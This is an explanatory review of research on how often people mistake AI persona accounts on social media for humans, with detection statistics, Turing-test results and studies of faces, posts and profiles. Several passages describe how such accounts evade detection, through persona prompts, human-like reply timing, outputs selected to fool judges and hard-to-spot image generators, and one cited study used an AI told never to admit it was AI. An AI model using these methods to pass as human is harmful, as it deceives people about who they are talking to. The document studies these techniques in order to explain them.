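# AI-generated accounts that pass as human on social media: how often people are fooled, and with what effects

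## What these accounts are and how being fooled is measured

An AI persona account is a social media account that presents itself as a human while AI writes most or all of what it says. It has a name, and usually a face and a life story, and it posts, comments or sends private messages. The AI is typically a large language model (LLM), a system like the one behind ChatGPT that is trained on text and writes by predicting what comes next. People who see the account may take it for a person, suspect it isn't one, or not think about it at all. Researchers try to find out how often each of these happens, and what happens when people believe the account is human.

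Automated accounts are much older than LLMs. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, trace their spread to Twitter, which was founded in 2006 and encouraged outside developers to run accounts with software. In 2010, a small network of such accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. Programs that could converse were still mostly a separate technology in 2018, found in customer service and voice assistants. LLMs combined the two, so an automated account can now answer a stranger's comment on almost any subject, in a consistent voice from day to day.

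### Accounts that resemble them

A social bot is any partly or fully automated social media account, whether or not it uses AI and whether or not it hides its nature. The term covers automated accounts that post earthquake warnings as well as those that repost a politician's slogans a thousand times a day. Some researchers reserve it for accounts that mimic people, as Gorwa and Guilbeault note, and the word "bot" alone has covered everything from search-engine crawlers to hijacked computers, so two estimates of the number of bots may count different things. The older kind of social bot follows a script in which a programmer has decided what it will post and what will trigger a post. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts these with bots that use an LLM to write text fitted to the context and the person addressed. A scripted bot can pass for human at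 a glance, for example in a list of followers, but it can do little with a question its programmer did not foresee.

Like AI-generated accounts that pass as human, sockpuppets use false identities, but people write their posts. The best-known operator was the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names. Readers deceived by a sockpuppet are wrong about who is writing and why, but they are right that the writer is human. Such an operation also has to pay people for the time they spend on each conversation, and an LLM removes much of that cost.

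Some AI characters are openly presented as AI. Users of the app SocialAI, released in September 2024, know that every other account they see there is AI. On an ordinary platform, a disclosure label tells users that an account or text is AI-generated. An openly labelled character may have a biography and a profile picture like any AI persona account, but it does not present itself as a human individual.

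Accounts of real people who use AI to help them write are harder to classify. Someone who drafts a post in a second language and has a model correct it is still speaking for herself, but someone who lets a model write all her replies while she sleeps is closer to running an AI persona account under her own name. Researchers call accounts that mix human and automated control cyborgs, and Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has established how much automation makes a person's account a cyborg, or a cyborg a bot. The phrase "most or all of what it says" sets the boundary by who wrote the words. Account holders can at least be asked about that, though an outsider can rarely check the answer.

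Impersonating a specific real person is another kind of deception. A cloned voice of a politician or a copy of a friend's profile exploits the trust people already have in that person, and the victim can in principle contact the real person to check. An AI persona account usually presents an invented person, so there is no original to compare it with, and the account has to earn people's trust.

### What such an account consists of

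The visible part of such an account is its profile, which includes a name, a picture and a few lines of biography. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe how an invented identity can combine many cues, including clothing, regional references, religious symbols and remarks about remembered political events. They worry that an operator can choose these cues so that a given community takes the account for one of its members.

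A model runs the profile, following a persona prompt that tells it which human character and manner of speaking to adopt. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had their models play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When another user writes something, software passes the thread to the model, which produces a reply in character. An account meant to last longer than one conversation also needs a record of earlier exchanges, or it will soon contradict itself about its job or its children. The timing of its replies has to seem human too. People sleep, get distracted and take a while to type, so an account that answers every message immediately, at any hour, gives itself away. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that varied posting rhythms, slang that suits the setting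 and photorealistic pictures can get round detection systems that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike.

The amount of human supervision varies widely. The 2026 paper on automated disinformation describes increasing levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. At the next, people direct many accounts that each keep a distinct identity. Above that, AI agents change their messages and targets in response to what users do, with less supervision. At the highest level, which is speculative, the agents revise a campaign's intermediate goals themselves. The paper reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous networks running influence operations at scale, and describes mixed human and AI operations as likely to come first. The level of supervision doesn't affect whether an account counts as an AI persona account,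 because the reader is talking to a model even if a person chooses every topic and approves every post.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose researchers show a judge a mix of AI and human accounts and ask which are AI. The judge may be a person or a classifier, a program that sorts texts or accounts into AI and human. The hit rate is the share of AI accounts the judge correctly calls AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human accounts the judge wrongly calls AI. Both rates can also be calculated for single posts or conversations.

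A hit rate means very little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Take an invented example, in which two judges each look at 100 AI accounts and 100 human ones:

| | AI accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | Verdicts right, of 200 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 32 | 28 | 104 (52%) | 0.12 |
| Second judge | 70 | 66 | 104 (52%) | 0.11 |

The two judges are about equally good at telling AI accounts from humans, but the second is much more willing to say "AI". The second judge correctly identifies 70 AI accounts, compared with 32 for the first, but also mistakes two thirds of the real people for AI. The first judge is right about 72 humans and the second about 34, so each is right 104 times in total. Comparing only their hit rates would make the second judge seem far better.

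Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates those two things. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about picking a signal out of noise, and the formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. The measure assumes that every account gives the judge some degree of an impression of artificiality. Impressions from human accounts form one bell curve and impressions from AI accounts form another. The judge picks a threshold and says "AI" to everything above it. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Moving the threshold raises or lowers hits and false alarms together but doesn't change d′. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. A judge with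 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1. For the first invented judge, d′ is −0.47 − (−0.58) = 0.11, and for the second it is 0.52 − 0.41 = 0.11.

The criterion c measures the position of the threshold and equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "AI", and a negative c means the judge says it freely. The first judge's c is about 0.5 and the second's is about −0.5. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a training session in which analysts saw 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. That imbalance could easily leave people calling everything fake, which would raise their hit rate without making them any better at telling AI images from real ones, so the researchers calculated d′ and c separately to check.

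One experiment produced results close to those of the first invented judge. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), participants were asked about teammates they had just worked with in a text chat. They called 31.7% of the AI teammates AI, and 27.6% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of 0.117 with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Reporting only that people spotted nearly a third of the AIs would be accurate but misleading, because they called humans AI almost as often.

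### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all accounts in a setting that are in fact AI. Most experiments set it near one half, for convenience. Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ do not depend on it, because each rate looks at AI accounts or human accounts alone. Overall accuracy does depend on it, heavily. Put the two invented judges on a platform where one account in ten is AI, and let each look at 1,000 accounts. The first is now right 68% of the time and the second 38%, though neither has changed in any way. Someone who called every account human would beat both with 90%. (For a platform deciding whom to suspend, a low base rate has the further consequence that most of the accounts it flags may belong to real people.)

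*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts show bot-like characteristics. That estimate covers social bots of every kind, so it is of little use for judging how many accounts are AI personas.

A judge's belief about the base rate also matters. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers told language models acting as judges that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. This information should change how readily a judge says "AI" without changing the judge's sensitivity. A base rate of 20% means odds of one to four that a text is AI, and 80% means four to one, so an ideal judge's odds on any given text should be sixteen times higher at 80% than at 20%. Human participants bring their own beliefs about the base rate, whether or not they are given a figure. Someone convinced that half of the internet is fake will produce more hits and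 more false alarms on the same accounts than someone who has never considered it.

### Win rates, and what counts as chance

Other experiments compare an AI directly with a human. In the three-party Turing test, for instance, a judge chats with one of each and then says which was the person. The AI's win rate is the share of trials in which the judge picks it as the human. Jones and Bergen reported a win rate of 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt. Judges had to choose one of the two, so they were right in the remaining 27% of trials.

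Judges were right 27% of the time. If they had simply been unable to tell the two apart, they would have been right about 50% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have raised their accuracy to 73%, so something did distinguish the conversations, but judges misread it. Their sensitivity, d′, was therefore below zero.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a case where the cause was visible. Judges, including GPT-4, saw pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by an AI. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, its d′ was −1.11, because it treated length as a sign of a human writer when the longer answers in that set tended to come from the AI. When it had to pick the AI answer from the same sort of pair, it correctly associated length with the AI and scored 0.79. The two questions are logically equivalent, because finding one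 answer identifies the other, but people also did better with one than the other. Against answers by the newer GPT-5, human judges had a d′ of 0.77 when looking for the AI and 0.27 when looking for the human. Two studies that word the question differently can therefore get different results without either being wrong.

A d′ near zero could mean that AI and human texts no longer differ, or that they differ in ways the judge does not use. In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and it separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 as a judge reached a d′ of about 2. People used only a little of the information available in the texts. A d′ near zero for human judges therefore depends on the people as well as the AI, and a classifier might still tell the texts apart.

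The chance level is 50% when the judge must choose between two equally common answers, but other setups have different chance levels. If one member of a group of three is AI and the task is to find it, guessing succeeds a third of the time. In *Represented but misread*, one set of chats contained 239 AI texts and 61 human ones, so a judge that answered "AI" every time would have been right in 80% of cases.

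An "I don't know" option also complicates measurement, because accuracy can fall below 50% even when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In the Finnish Turing test of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 47% of final verdicts were correct, 44% were incorrect and 8% were undecided, so correct verdicts led by one game out of 36. The study scored the difference between the correct and incorrect shares, which would be zero for guessing. In the teammate experiment by Yan and colleagues, 45% of all judgements were correct and 16% were "not sure". Excluding the "not sure" answers raises accuracy to 54%. Random answers would have been right about 52% of the time if they leaned towards "human" as much as participants did, because there were more human teammates than AI ones.

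### Noticing without being asked

All of these numbers measure prompted detection, which means recognising an AI when asked to look for one. On social media, detection is usually unprompted. Nobody has asked the user to look for an AI, and someone reading replies under a news story is thinking about the story.

Experiments fall at several points between the two. In a Turing test, the judge knows from the start that one partner is a machine and can spend the whole conversation trying to identify it. Yan and colleagues told participants only that they would work with other participants, then asked after the ten-minute discussion whether each teammate was human or AI. The question itself may well have raised doubts that participants hadn't had during the discussion. They judged 28% of real people to be AI, which is a high share, but this doesn't show that they were as suspicious while they were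 working.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) came closer to testing people who had not been prompted to look for an AI. Participants exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one of them an AI instructed never to admit it. Some reported a passing doubt, usually because the partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it and believed by the end of the week that they had been talking to a human. A study that counted any moment of suspicion as detection would have recorded these people as having detected the AI.

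That is one reason unprompted detection is hard to measure. Researchers have to wait for a sign of suspicion, such as a public accusation, a report to the platform or a remark in a later interview. A user who says nothing may have been fooled, may have been suspicious and kept quiet, or may not have cared. Researchers could find out by asking, but that would turn the test into a prompted one.

Prompted hit rates are probably an upper limit on how often people would notice an AI-generated post seen in passing in ordinary life. This is less clear for an account somebody deals with for months, because a real user can do things that most experiments do not allow, like scrolling back through old posts or asking a mutual acquaintance.

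### Truth-default theory

The main theory of why prompting makes such a difference is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed for lies between people. It holds that people assume honesty until something triggers suspicion, and that until then the possibility of a lie does not come to mind. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists triggers that include signs of a hidden goal, inconsistencies and warnings from a third party. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) adds that asking people to rate somebody's honesty is also a trigger, because it brings dishonesty to their attention. This affects nearly every experiment in the field.

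His favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as a participant in a psychology study. Real participants almost never suspect confederates, and he writes that their accuracy in detecting them is "near zero, not 54%".

The 54% is the average score in experiments that do ask people to sort lies from truths, where guessing gives 50%. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a large meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which people correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. If the task is to detect lies, that is a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.2. Even people who know that some of the statements are lies lean towards belief, and warning them reduces that lean without removing it. By Levine's account, a warning improves accuracy on lies, reduces it on truths, and leaves total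 accuracy about the same, which is also how the first invented judge differs from the second.

Levine at first thought the tendency to believe others was lazy thinking. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he explains that he now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could hold a conversation while checking every sentence.

The theory concerns honesty, but Yan and colleagues argue that people similarly presume their partner is human unless given cause to doubt it. The confederate example makes this plausible, since a confederate lies about who he is. If the theory does extend this far, this presumption also serves people well only where deception is rare, and it becomes less reliable as the share of AI persona accounts rises.

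Levine's theory also bears on the 27% accuracy. He argues that most of the signs people look for in liars are merely useless, so relying on them cannot push accuracy far below chance. Accuracy falls that low only when a sign points firmly the wrong way, or when the people being judged are unusual, such as smooth liars or honest people who seem shifty. He considers such a group unrepresentative of people in general. However, a well-chosen persona prompt can make a model behave like a smooth liar, and an operator can run as many copies of it as they like.

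Not everyone accepts that people believe what they read online by default. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This lean towards disbelief suggests that years of warnings about misinformation may have changed how people read. How much the finding counts against Levine depends on whether the participants were asked to judge if claims were true. His theory allows that such a question can trigger suspicion, and its strongest prediction is about users who have not been asked.

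## Experiments in which people judge single posts, faces and profiles

In the simplest tests of prompted detection, people see a post, a face or a profile and judge whether AI made it. They can't reply to it or look anything up, and they know that some of the material is fake. Many such tests exist because they are cheap to run online. Accuracy ranges from slightly below chance to nearly 80%, and much of that variation comes from what people saw and how researchers asked the question.

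### Short texts

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people could tell if a self-description written for an employer, a date or a guest came from a person or a language model. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read 7,600 self-descriptions, some from real online platforms and some from language models that the researchers had customised for the purpose. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was similar when the researchers paid participants for correct answers about dating profiles (51.6%) and when they told participants after each professional profile whether they had been right (51.2%).

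People were slightly better at telling ChatGPT 3.5's writing from human writing. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) had 187 young American adults judge 96 short news texts one at a time. Half were real posts by news organisations and science outlets, and ChatGPT wrote the other half to match them in topic and length. Participants judged 53% of the AI texts and 39% of the human texts to be AI-written. They were correct 57% of the time overall, with an average d′ (a measure of discrimination, where 0 is chance) of 0.40. General news was easier to judge (0.54) than science (0.21).

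After half of the texts, chosen at random, the same people saw two reader comments side by side, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and had to pick the human one. This time they were right 78% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a judge who sees a pair gets two chances to notice something. Signal detection theory says how much that should help:

accuracy with pairs = Φ(d′ / √2)

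Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A d′ of 0.40 gives 61%, so the pairing accounts for only about 4 of the 21 extra points. To reach 78%, a judge needs a d′ of about 1.1, which would mean about 71% correct on comments seen one at a time. ChatGPT's comments therefore seem to have been easier to spot than its news posts. One likely reason is that news organisations write in a tidy style that ChatGPT also produces by default, whereas the human comments were whatever readers had typed. The researchers also gave ChatGPT no persona, asking only for a comment of a certain length in a social media style.

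Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, tested whole threads and newer models. They took real Reddit discussions from December 2023, gave the users invented names and profile pictures, and kept the order of replies and the approximate length of every comment. Then they had either GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B write new text for each comment in turn. In May 2025, 203 participants compared real and artificial threads side by side and correctly identified the human one 61% of the time. They mistook the AI thread for the human one 44% of the time when Llama had written it and 34% of the time when GPT-4o had.

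Bouleimen and colleagues count anything above 30% as passing a Turing test, but participants could still tell the threads apart somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. By the formula above, their 61% accuracy with pairs implies a d′ of about 0.4, well below the 1.1 for ChatGPT's comments a year or two earlier. Part of the difference may be due to the two experiments having different participants and topics. The researchers prompted the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no individual characters, so a more careful operator could probably do better. Longer threads didn't reliably help participants, who did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with sixteen, perhaps because they got tired.

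*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) found that people were correct 42% of the time when judging whether replies came from bots or humans. The replies were taken from an earlier experiment at Notre Dame, in which people had talked with AI accounts on a trial social network. The AI accounts ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each with a persona prompt. In the follow-up, 1,095 people read the first five replies in each of two threads and clicked on those they thought came from bots. Any reply they left alone counted as a verdict of "human", so the 42% score may not mean they did worse than guessing.

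AI accounts wrote about 85% of the replies in the full collection. If the replies shown to participants had the same mix, someone who randomly marked 40% of them as AI-written would be right 43% of the time (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15). The participants' 42% accuracy is therefore consistent with guessing and marking too few replies as AI-written, even if nothing misled them. Two of the 1,095 participants judged all ten replies correctly, compared with about one expected from coin-flipping.

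A newer model can be easier to spot than an older one. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected short justifications of decisions, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, from people and from two old OpenAI models, davinci-002 and its successor davinci-003. For each model, about 77 participants tried to tell its justifications from the human ones, earning five cents for every correct answer. They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, which was more pedantic and tended to repeat the wording of the question before answering it.

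The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers, following human examples, to make them shorter and add typing errors. Accuracy fell for every type of scenario, although it stayed above chance. So a model's default writing style matters a good deal, and an operator can change it with an instruction or two, or by training the model further on real posts.

Public quizzes collect more judgements, but from a less controlled group. In an online quiz from Lancaster University (2026), each visitor sorts 15 positive hotel reviews into human and AI. The average score was 60.7% correct in February, with 589 scored responses, and 64.8% by 20 July 2026, with 7,066. Press coverage brought in many new players during the rise, so it may only reflect a change in who was playing. People who seek out such a test are probably more interested in AI than most social media users.

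### What people look for

Jakesch and colleagues noticed that their participants agreed with one another slightly more often than people who guess would. Since they were hardly ever better than chance, they must have shared some wrong ideas about how AI writes. The researchers asked participants to explain some judgements, and then checked statistically which features of a text went with a verdict of "AI" and which went with a text that really was AI. These often differed:

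| Feature of the text | How participants tended to read it | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| "I" and "my", family topics | Human | Nothing |
| Greater length, talk of the past | Human | Nothing |

The AI texts had some flaws that could help people identify them. A separate group of 1,300 people, asked only whether a text was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, marked 12.7% of AI texts as repetitive, compared with 7.1% of human ones. Classifying a text as AI if any of its two or three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who were trying to identify the AI texts. Those people noticed some of the same flaws but also relied on irrelevant features.

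Mistakes that people share can also be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which texts people would take for human, then used them to select the AI self-descriptions most likely to pass as human. New participants took 65.7% of these for human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. This corresponds to a hit rate of 34.3% and a false-alarm rate of 48.3%, giving a d′ of about −0.36. Selecting among the existing language model's outputs was enough to achieve this, without a better model.

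Typing errors are one example of a cue whose value varies between experiments. In the self-description experiments, participants were slightly inclined to take bad grammar as a sign of a machine, although in those texts it was a sign of a human author. In the moral Turing test, participants took typos as a sign of a human author, which was correct for the models' unedited answers. After rewriting, the AI answers had as many typos as the human ones, but participants still relied on typos, though less strongly. They also took use of the first person as a sign of a human author, and this remained correct after the rewriting.

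Bouleimen and colleagues examined the explanations given by the 58 people who found the human thread at least 80% of the time. Of these explanations, 82.5% mentioned style, such as polished wording, excessive politeness or a lack of sarcasm. About a fifth described the AI users as agreeing with each other too much or having no personality. Several people said that the AI comments were too long, although the researchers had matched the lengths.

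These observations are plausible, but each person judged only about six pairs. If all 203 participants had been equally good, with a 61% chance of getting each pair right, about a quarter of them would still have scored at least 80% by luck. The actual share was 29%, so most of these "best judges" may have been ordinary judges who got lucky, and their advice deserves less weight than it seems to.

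A vague sense of unease might also help people spot bots. Radivojevic and colleagues found that participants felt less comfortable with replies they thought came from bots than with those they thought came from humans. The researchers asked about comfort only after participants had judged the replies, though, so the judgment may have caused the discomfort.

### Faces and other pictures

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) summarises the best-known experiments on faces, which Nightingale and Farid published in 2022. In the first, 315 participants classified 128 faces, some real and some made with the program StyleGAN2, and were right 48.2% of the time. White faces were the hardest to classify, and white male faces were harder than white female ones. Nightingale and Farid suspected that the program had been trained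 mostly on pictures of white people and so produced more convincing white faces. Another 223 people rated the AI faces as 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

*What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) reports that accuracy in the second experiment rose to 59% after people had seen material pointing out typical flaws. Sulimani and colleagues write that feedback after every face brought no improvement. These accounts can both be true if the material helped and the feedback added nothing further. Even after training, people misjudged about four faces in ten.

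People did better in Sulimani and colleagues' own experiment, where 54 participants correctly identified 64.9% of AI faces and 64.7% of real ones (a d′ of about 0.76). They showed no bias towards answering "AI" or "real". Their accuracy is surprising at first, because the pictures were grey and cropped to an oval, which removed the hair, earrings and background where image generators often make mistakes.

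The participants had some help, however. They had already seen every face twice in earlier parts of the experiment. The AI faces were also rated clearly more attractive, averaging 4.58 out of 7 against 3.55 for the real ones. All the real faces came from one research database and all the AI faces from one website, so any consistent difference between the two collections could have served as a clue. Two thirds of participants said they had gone by skin texture, such as whether it was too smooth, and 44% mentioned gut feeling. Participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

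Accuracy varies widely across other picture studies that Högemann and colleagues review. In one with 1,276 participants, people were right about 46.6% of pictures of faces. In another, with over 50,000 participants and almost 750,000 judgements, they correctly identified 76% of AI photographs and 74% of real ones, which is a d′ of about 1.35. The pictures in that study included full-length figures and groups as well as portraits, and the AI ones were made with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. An AI persona account can manage with one portrait, and a tightly framed portrait has much less that can go wrong than a group scene with many hands and a lot of background.

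Averages can also understate how well the best generator fools people. Högemann and colleagues tested pictures without people (landscapes, buildings and rooms), which a fake account might post as holiday or home photos. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults detected 63.7% of the AI pictures overall, but only 29% of those made with a generator called FLUX.1-dev. An operator can choose the generator whose pictures are hardest to detect and discard any that look wrong.

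### Whole profiles

A complete profile gives people more evidence to judge than a face or a text alone, because the name might not suit the face, or the face might not suit the opinions. In May 2022, Rossi, Kwon and colleagues showed 375 Americans profiles in a mock Twitter feed (*Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?*, 2023). Each fake profile had a StyleGAN face, a name put together by a script and one post about the war in Ukraine written by GPT-3. The researchers told participants that some accounts were bots and asked them to label four, drawn from nine fake profiles and nine real ones.

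Participants identified 18.2% of the fake profiles as bots, but they also called 20.3% of the real profiles bots. They were simply guessing, with a strong preference for "human" (d′ was about −0.08 and the criterion c about 0.87), so the 18.2% figure alone would exaggerate how convincing the fakes were. When participants rated how likely each account was to be a bot, on a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were close to the middle, at 3.19 for the fakes and 3.26 for the real profiles. They seem to have answered "human" when they couldn't tell, although 83% agreed that the task had been easy.

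Rossi and colleagues wanted to learn which part of a profile reveals that it is fake, but they found no such part. Participants gave the picture, name, handle and post middling suspicion scores, whether the profile was real or fake. The study used only eighteen profiles, all of white men. Most of the real ones belonged to journalists, politicians and other public figures with verified accounts, who may write more polished posts than ordinary users.

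The table below puts the main results on one scale. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every row. Values of d′ marked with an asterisk are estimated from accuracy alone, assuming that the judges favoured neither answer.

| Study | Material | AI | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Profiles | GPT-3, StyleGAN | 49% | −0.1 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Self-descriptions | Customised models, before 2023 | 50–52% | 0–0.1* |
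| Garcia and colleagues | Justifications | davinci-002 | 64% | 0.7* |
| Garcia and colleagues | Justifications | davinci-003 | 71% | 1.1* |
| Chein and colleagues | News posts | ChatGPT 3.5 | 57% | 0.4 |
| Chein and colleagues | Comments, in pairs | ChatGPT 3.5 | 78% | 1.1* |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Threads, in pairs | Llama 3 70B | 56% | 0.2* |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Threads, in pairs | GPT-4o | 66% | 0.6* |
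| Sulimani and colleagues | Cropped faces | Generated Photos website | 65% | 0.8 |

People's ability to tell AI from human material (d′) does not decline steadily from older models to newer ones. With ChatGPT 3.5, d′ was 0.4 in one case and 1.1 in another, so the material matters at least as much as the model. None of these experiments used a model from 2026, and most gave the model little or no persona to play, so they can't show how well people would detect a current model carefully set up to pass as a person.

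### A company's simulation

The most widely reported recent figure comes from Surfshark, a seller of online security products, which announced in September 2026 that 1,722 people had recognised about 40% of the bot comments in a simulated social media discussion. *Žmonės nepastebi 60 proc. DI botų socialiniuose tinkluose* (Lrytas, 2026) reports that participants recognised 50.2% of hostile bots and 38% of friendly ones. They recognised over 60% of bots that used a lot of emojis and 35% of those that wrote naturally.

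Lrytas reports these hit rates without a false-alarm rate, so players may simply have suspected every angry comment and every string of emojis, including those by real people.

Surfshark ran an earlier round of the same game, designed by students at Malmö University, for a week in 2026 at an exhibition in Milan. The 710 players had two minutes to find ten bot comments in a discussion. On average, they found 58% of them, and 66% of their accusations were right, a figure that Surfshark calls "accuracy". These averages mean that a typical player caught about six bots and accused about three real people. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require the number of human comments on the screen.

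Players found 71% of the bots in a discussion of data centres and 49% in one about women's rights. Surfshark attributes the difference to emotion, which may be right, but the comments also differed, and the bots on one topic may have been better written. The drop from 58% in the first round to 40% by September is also hard to interpret, because the later players were a different and more international group. Players had only two minutes, so some of the bots they "missed" may have been comments they didn't have time to read.

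### Who does better

Some people are better at this than others. In Chein and colleagues' experiment, the top tenth of participants judged more than 70% of the 96 news texts correctly. Fewer than 1% of average judges would score that high by luck. People who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning, in which they completed visual patterns, tended to do better. In a regression, a person one standard deviation above the mean on that test had a d′ about 0.17 higher and was right about 6 percentage points more often with the paired comments. Empathy made no difference.

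In an exploratory analysis, Chein and colleagues found that the heaviest users of phones and social media were no better at telling AI texts from human ones, and were somewhat more likely to take AI texts for human. Overall sensitivity had no significant relation to phone use, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Age comes up repeatedly, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Among Radivojevic and colleagues' participants, those aged 25 to 34 were right 47.2% of the time and those over 55 were right 39.8%. Men were slightly more accurate than women. But older people and women were also less inclined to judge that a reply came from a bot, which by itself lowers accuracy when most replies do. They may have been just as good as younger people and men at telling bots from humans.

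Surfshark's first round gives better evidence on this point. Players aged 41 to 50 caught 42% of the bots, and 59% of their accusations were right. For players up to 20, the figures were nearly 65% and over 71%. These figures imply roughly three false accusations per game in both groups, so the older players caught fewer bots but wrongly accused about as many humans. This suggests a difference in ability, or in reading speed, since the game was timed. However, the older group had only about 50 people. Högemann and colleagues also found that older participants caught fewer AI pictures, while Jakesch and colleagues found no difference between demographic groups.

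Professional knowledge of writing gives people only a limited advantage in detecting AI text. Chein and colleagues review several comparisons of experts and novices. High school teachers picked the human essay from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 62% for their students, but college faculty were no better than their students at detecting AI writing. Doctoral students in computer science were much better at judging scientific abstracts than encyclopedia-style articles. Skill seems to depend on familiarity with the particular kind of text.

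Someone who can recognise an AI-written article may therefore lose much of that advantage when judging a two-line reply on a subject they don't follow. A short post also gives readers less evidence. People judged the longer AI-written texts more accurately even in Chein and colleagues' study, where texts averaged about 50 words. None of these comparisons tested the same experts on both long articles and short posts, so we don't know how much of the skill carries over.

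Training has had mixed results. Feedback did not improve readers' accuracy in judging professional self-descriptions, and trained viewers of StyleGAN2 faces reached 59% accuracy. In the 2026 study of intelligence analysts, a training session improved their ability to tell AI images from real ones. Pointing out flaws in pictures may work better than correcting people's intuitions about prose, because people can be shown a flaw in a picture. The benefit may not last, since a new generator won't necessarily produce the same flaws.

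### History, conversation and not looking

On a real platform, a suspicious reader can open the account and scroll back through its posts. Rossi and colleagues expect that this would make fake profiles much easier to spot, and Surfshark advises checking when an account was created and whether it keeps repeating itself. If every post gave a reader independent evidence worth a d′ of 0.4, 25 posts together would give a d′ of 2, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of posts. The gain may be much smaller in practice, because posts by one account are far from independent. A reader who wrongly takes family stories as a sign of a human will make the same mistake about all 25 posts. In the Reddit threads, sixteen comments were no easier to judge than one.

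Readers on social media can also ask an account questions. The operator may have picked a post from several drafts, but a reply to an unexpected question has to come quickly and fit everything the account has said before. Such exchanges could expose a model that contradicts itself, but they could also let a fluent one charm readers. Tests that use only fixed posts, faces or profiles can't show which happens more often.

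Participants had to pay attention to what they were shown, which is the largest difference from ordinary use. In Rossi and colleagues' experiment, people spent almost eleven minutes on a task with only four profiles. Bouleimen and colleagues made participants write a comment of their own after each pair to keep them from skimming the threads. People scrolling through a feed may look at a post for a second or two and never ask who wrote it.

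## One-to-one conversations with a hidden AI

When judges questioned an AI live and compared it with a real person, they picked the most convincing AI as the human more often than they picked the person.

### The three-party test

The experiment is a version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to ask whether machines can think. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI at the same time. Messages could be up to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their minds, judges said which partner was human, how sure they were and why.

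Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. They did not find out after each round whether the verdict was right. This produced 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. ELIZA was included as a check, because if judges had failed to tell even ELIZA from a person, a result near 50% for a modern model would have meant only that they weren't trying or that the test was too crude to show a difference.

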